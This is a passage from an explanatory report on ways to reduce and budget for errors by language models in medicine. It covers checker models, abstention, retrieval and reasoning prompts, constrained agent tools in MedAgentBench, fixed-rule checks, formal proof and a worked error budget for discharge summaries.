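A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats, because different models have partly different weaknesses. But it will also flag some true statements, and when most statements are true, these false alarms can outnumber the errors it catches. Suppose a summary contains 60 statements, one of them false, and the checker catches 80% of false statements but also flags 5% of true ones. On average, it will flag about three true statements per summary and will catch the false one four times in five, so nearly 80% of its flags will be false alarms. A doctor who notices this may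 stop reading the flags. In the Scout study, most of the flags that Gao and colleagues reviewed were false alarms.

Checkers seem to work best when they have something definite to compare. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught false reports that it could compare with the files, but the AI reviewer's sound objections led only to added caveats. Developers who add a checker therefore also have to decide what happens when it flags a problem. If a laboratory value is wrong, the software can block the summary until someone corrects it, but there is no such simple remedy for a weak experiment.

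### Declining to answer

Abstention means that the system passes a case to a person when its confidence is too low. How well this works is measured by coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and by the error rate on those cases. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. Its developer sets it to pass the 200 least confident readings to a radiologist, and these include 60 of the errors. The system now answers 80% of cases (its coverage), and its error rate on those cases falls from 10% to 5% (40 of 800). If the confidence scores were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 scans would include only about 20 errors, and the error rate would stay at about 10%. Abstention therefore depends on discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which the agents in the CORE-Bench reproduction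 tests lacked.

Agreement between runs can replace a confidence score. If a hospital accepted a CliniCARE-Bench verdict only when all three runs agreed, and sent the other cases to staff, many of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong, as described earlier. With GPT-5.5, staff would receive 23% of the cases and about half of the errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would receive 22% of the cases but only about a third of the errors.

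Some scoring rules discourage systems from declining to answer. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), an MIT-led study, uses a benchmark called Med-HALT, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. If declining to answer scores zero, a system gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 20%. Few doctors would want a diagnosis with so low a chance of being right. A hospital can set a larger penalty in its own tests, so that a system gains by answering only when it reaches the level of confidence its doctors require.

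The study also discusses conformal prediction, which returns a list of possible answers instead of one answer or none. For example, a developer runs a diagnostic system on several hundred past patients and finds the score that the right diagnosis reached in 90% of them. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that reaches that score. A doctor can use a list of two diagnoses, but a list of fifteen is little help. The 90% success rate is an average over patients like the earlier ones, so the list could include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases but only half of those with a rare one.

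Coverage can also be lower for particular patients, such as those at the Thai eye-screening clinics that had no room dark enough for clear photographs. A hospital should therefore report coverage separately for each clinic and group of patients. It also needs enough staff to handle the cases the system returns to them, which will tend to be the hardest.

### Retrieved sources and reasoning

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen collection, such as clinical guidelines, for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since, and a reader can check the passages. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, so each step can build on the text of the earlier ones.

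*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports tests of 11 models on seven tasks and defines hallucination broadly, to include faulty logic as well as invented facts. Reasoning before answering significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so its errors fell by more than three-quarters.

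Retrieval had less consistent effects. The researchers also tested somewhat older models on Med-HALT, comparing a plain question with four remedies: a cautionary instruction, step-by-step reasoning, retrieval from a medical knowledge base, and an internet search. Reasoning helped most models. Searching helped one of the strongest models a good deal but did little for two others, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers suggest that retrieval works less well when a model cannot easily reconcile the passages with what it learned in training. An irrelevant or outdated passage can also introduce an error that the model would otherwise not have made.

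Physicians attributed 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about cause or the order of events, and the rest to other problems such as gaps in knowledge. Retrieval supplies missing facts, so it probably would not prevent most of these errors. Another part of the study supports this, because models omitted facts even when the prompt included the text of the published hospital case they were asked about. One answer left out a markedly raised lactate level, and a timeline of another case left out the patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use.

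The seven general-purpose models gave answers free of hallucinations more often than the four medical ones (medians of 76.6% and 51.3%). The researchers conclude that broad training and reasoning ability matter more for safety than medical specialisation. That may be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialisation, because the two groups also differ in size, age and developer. A fairer test would compare one model before and after medical training.

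The team also surveyed 70 clinicians. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations, and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage gives a whole number of clinicians out of 70, so some probably skipped questions. As explained earlier, the first figure isn't an error rate.

The study raises more doubts about asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer. The gains can be unreliable because the revision depends on the same reasoning ability that produced the mistake.

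### Tools that limit what an agent can do

Another approach is to make some errors impossible. In the first version of MedAgentBench, the simulated hospital record system described earlier, an agent had to write out each request to the record server, including the address. The best model completed 69.67% of the 300 tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave the agent a separate tool for each kind of request. To order a test, the agent fills in fields such as the patient and the test code, and ordinary software builds the request, so an order can no longer go to a badly written address.

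At the same time, Chen and colleagues wrote new instructions that told the agent to plan first and to check every condition before acting. They also added examples of good and bad answers, a calculator, and a tool that formats the final answer correctly. With all the changes combined, GPT-4.1 completed 91% of the tasks.

This result does not show which change mattered most. The 69.67% came from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues also compare the old and new designs with GPT-4.1 in both. That removes the difference in models, but everything else still changes at once. To separate the effects, they would have to remove one part at a time and repeat the test. Their tasks cost about three cents each on average, so a full run without the calculator, for example, would cost roughly $9. A hospital that wanted to copy only the tools would need that information, because the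 instructions may account for much of the improvement.

The researchers then added a memory, which raised the success rate to 98%. When the agent failed a task, a model compared the agent's answer with the expected one and wrote a short instruction that the agent would see in later tasks. In one task, the agent had to find the patient's last HbA1c result, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and order a new test if the result was more than a year old. Some patients had no result, and the task description didn't cover that case. The memory included an instruction to order the test for these patients.

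This partly teaches the agent the benchmark's convention for interpreting an ambiguous sentence. A hospital might value that, because it has its own conventions, but a clinician would have to supply the right answer for every failure. The published percentages are also consistent with a score over all 300 tasks, including those the memories came from, which would slightly overstate the memory's benefit. An instruction added for one task can also affect others. After the HbA1c memory was added, the agent also stopped ordering unnecessary follow-up tests for patients with normal potassium. That side effect was good, but a hospital should rerun its whole test set after adding each memory because other side effects might be harmful.

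The agent succeeded on 88.67% of 300 new tasks, below the 95% that Chen and colleagues consider necessary for patient safety. A physician chose ten types of task from another model's suggestions, and the team made 30 versions of each. Because the tasks cover closer to ten situations than 300, a different choice of ten types could have given quite a different score.

The remaining errors occurred in decisions that such tools leave to the agent. When asked to stop every drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, the agent cancelled one order for ondansetron but missed another because it named the drug only in free text, without a code. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents propose changes to medication and leave the decision to a physician. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' least consistent set of runs, the address of an order varied between runs on 12 of 43 tasks, and its clinical content varied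 on 28. A tool that builds the address can prevent the first problem, but it wouldn't catch a wrong dose. Bellibatlu and colleagues also note that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee more consistent orders. Nobody has yet published results from running their test on the new design.

### Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

Ordinary software can check some outputs against a fixed rule, which avoids relying on one model to judge another. The simplest example is a dose limit. If an agent orders ten times the usual amount of a drug, the software always blocks the order, no matter how convincing the agent's explanation is. However, a dose limit will not block a normal dose of the wrong drug.

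In a laboratory, a unit test serves a similar purpose. It is a short program that runs part of an analysis and compares the output with the expected result. In the memory-loss example described earlier, merging two tables silently dropped a third of the patients. A test that counts the patients before and after the merge would have stopped the analysis. But someone has to think of the test. If the agent writes both the analysis and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, an agent that treats a visit to a memory clinic as evidence of memory loss will write tests that only check whether it counted the visits correctly.

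Researchers can also have a model write a program to calculate a number instead of stating the number directly. Chen and colleagues' calculator works this way, and they credit it with a large improvement on a task that involved averaging vital signs. The arithmetic is then right, and anyone can rerun it, but a person or another test still has to check that the program averages the right measurements.

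Fixed rules can also reject good answers. One of the new MedAgentBench tasks asked for a patient's average heart rate over two periods. When neither period had data, the agent returned one code for "no result" instead of the two that the scoring program required, and the program marked the answer wrong. On a ward, a rule this strict would block correct orders, and staff would soon look for ways around it.

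Formal proof is the strictest check of this kind. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

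For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, readers don't need to trust the model's reasoning. They still need to confirm that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the text, since a slip in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Mathematicians have to check the arguments in the other manuscripts in the usual way, which will take a long time with hundreds of papers at once. Formal proof has only limited use in medicine. An engineer could prove that an infusion pump's software never exceeds its set rate, but not that a patient has sepsis.

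### An error budget for a summary tool

No remedy deals with every error, so a hospital has to combine several and work out whether the result is good enough. An error budget sets how many failures the hospital will tolerate and what it will do if there are more. All the figures in the following example are invented.

A hospital wants an LLM to draft discharge summaries. An audit finds dangerous errors in about ten of every 10,000 summaries its doctors write, so the hospital sets the same limit for errors that remain in the tool's summaries after all checks. The tool far exceeds this limit in a first test, so the hospital adds four measures.

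| Dangerous errors per 10,000 summaries | Wrong doses and values | Omissions | Other false statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts without any checks | 80 | 30 | 32 | 142 |
| Doctors write the summaries for the fifth of patients with the longest records | 40 | 15 | 16 | 71 |
| Software compares doses and values with the record and copies in the allergy list | 4 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| A second model checks each statement against the record | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
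| A doctor reviews the summary | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The first measure, a form of abstention, halves the error rate because the patients with the longest records accounted for 60% of the errors. The software check then removes nine in ten of the wrong doses and values, and two-thirds of the omissions. The second model catches half of the remaining false statements but no omissions. The doctor also catches half of the false statements but only one omission in five, for the reasons given earlier. As a result, the share of errors that are omissions rises from about a fifth to nearly half. If the hospital wanted to improve the tool further, a list of facts that every summary must contain would help more than another check for false statements.

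The total is just within the budget, assuming that each check works as well on the errors that reach it as it would on errors in general. In practice, a doctor may also tend to miss the plausible errors that get past the second model. If the doctor caught only a quarter of the remaining false statements, the total would be 11.5, which is over budget.

The hospital also can't easily prove the total rate of dangerous errors before launch. As calculated earlier, it would need about 3,000 summaries without a dangerous error, and a tool with a true rate of nine in 10,000 would pass that test only about 7% of the time. Measuring each check separately is much easier. For example, the hospital can put 200 wrong doses into old summaries and count how many the software catches. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the hospital should also include real errors from its silent run.

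After launch, senior doctors check 100 randomly chosen summaries a week against the full records. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, close to one full-time post. The hospital decides in advance to switch the tool off if the doctors find three dangerous errors in any block of 1,000 checked summaries. At the planned error rate, this would happen by chance in about 6% of blocks. The rule would detect a fivefold rise in the error rate in about 83% of blocks, but it would miss a doubling in nearly three-quarters of them.

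A block of 1,000 takes ten weeks, so the hospital also needs a faster signal. If the tool writes 2,000 summaries a week, the software should catch about seven dangerously wrong doses or values. Twenty in one week would almost never happen by chance, so the hospital treats that as a second reason to switch the tool off. It also switches the tool off if the company changes the model without notice, or if an investigation traces serious harm to a summary. The doctors then go back to writing every summary themselves, which is possible only if the hospital hasn't given the time the tool saved to other work.
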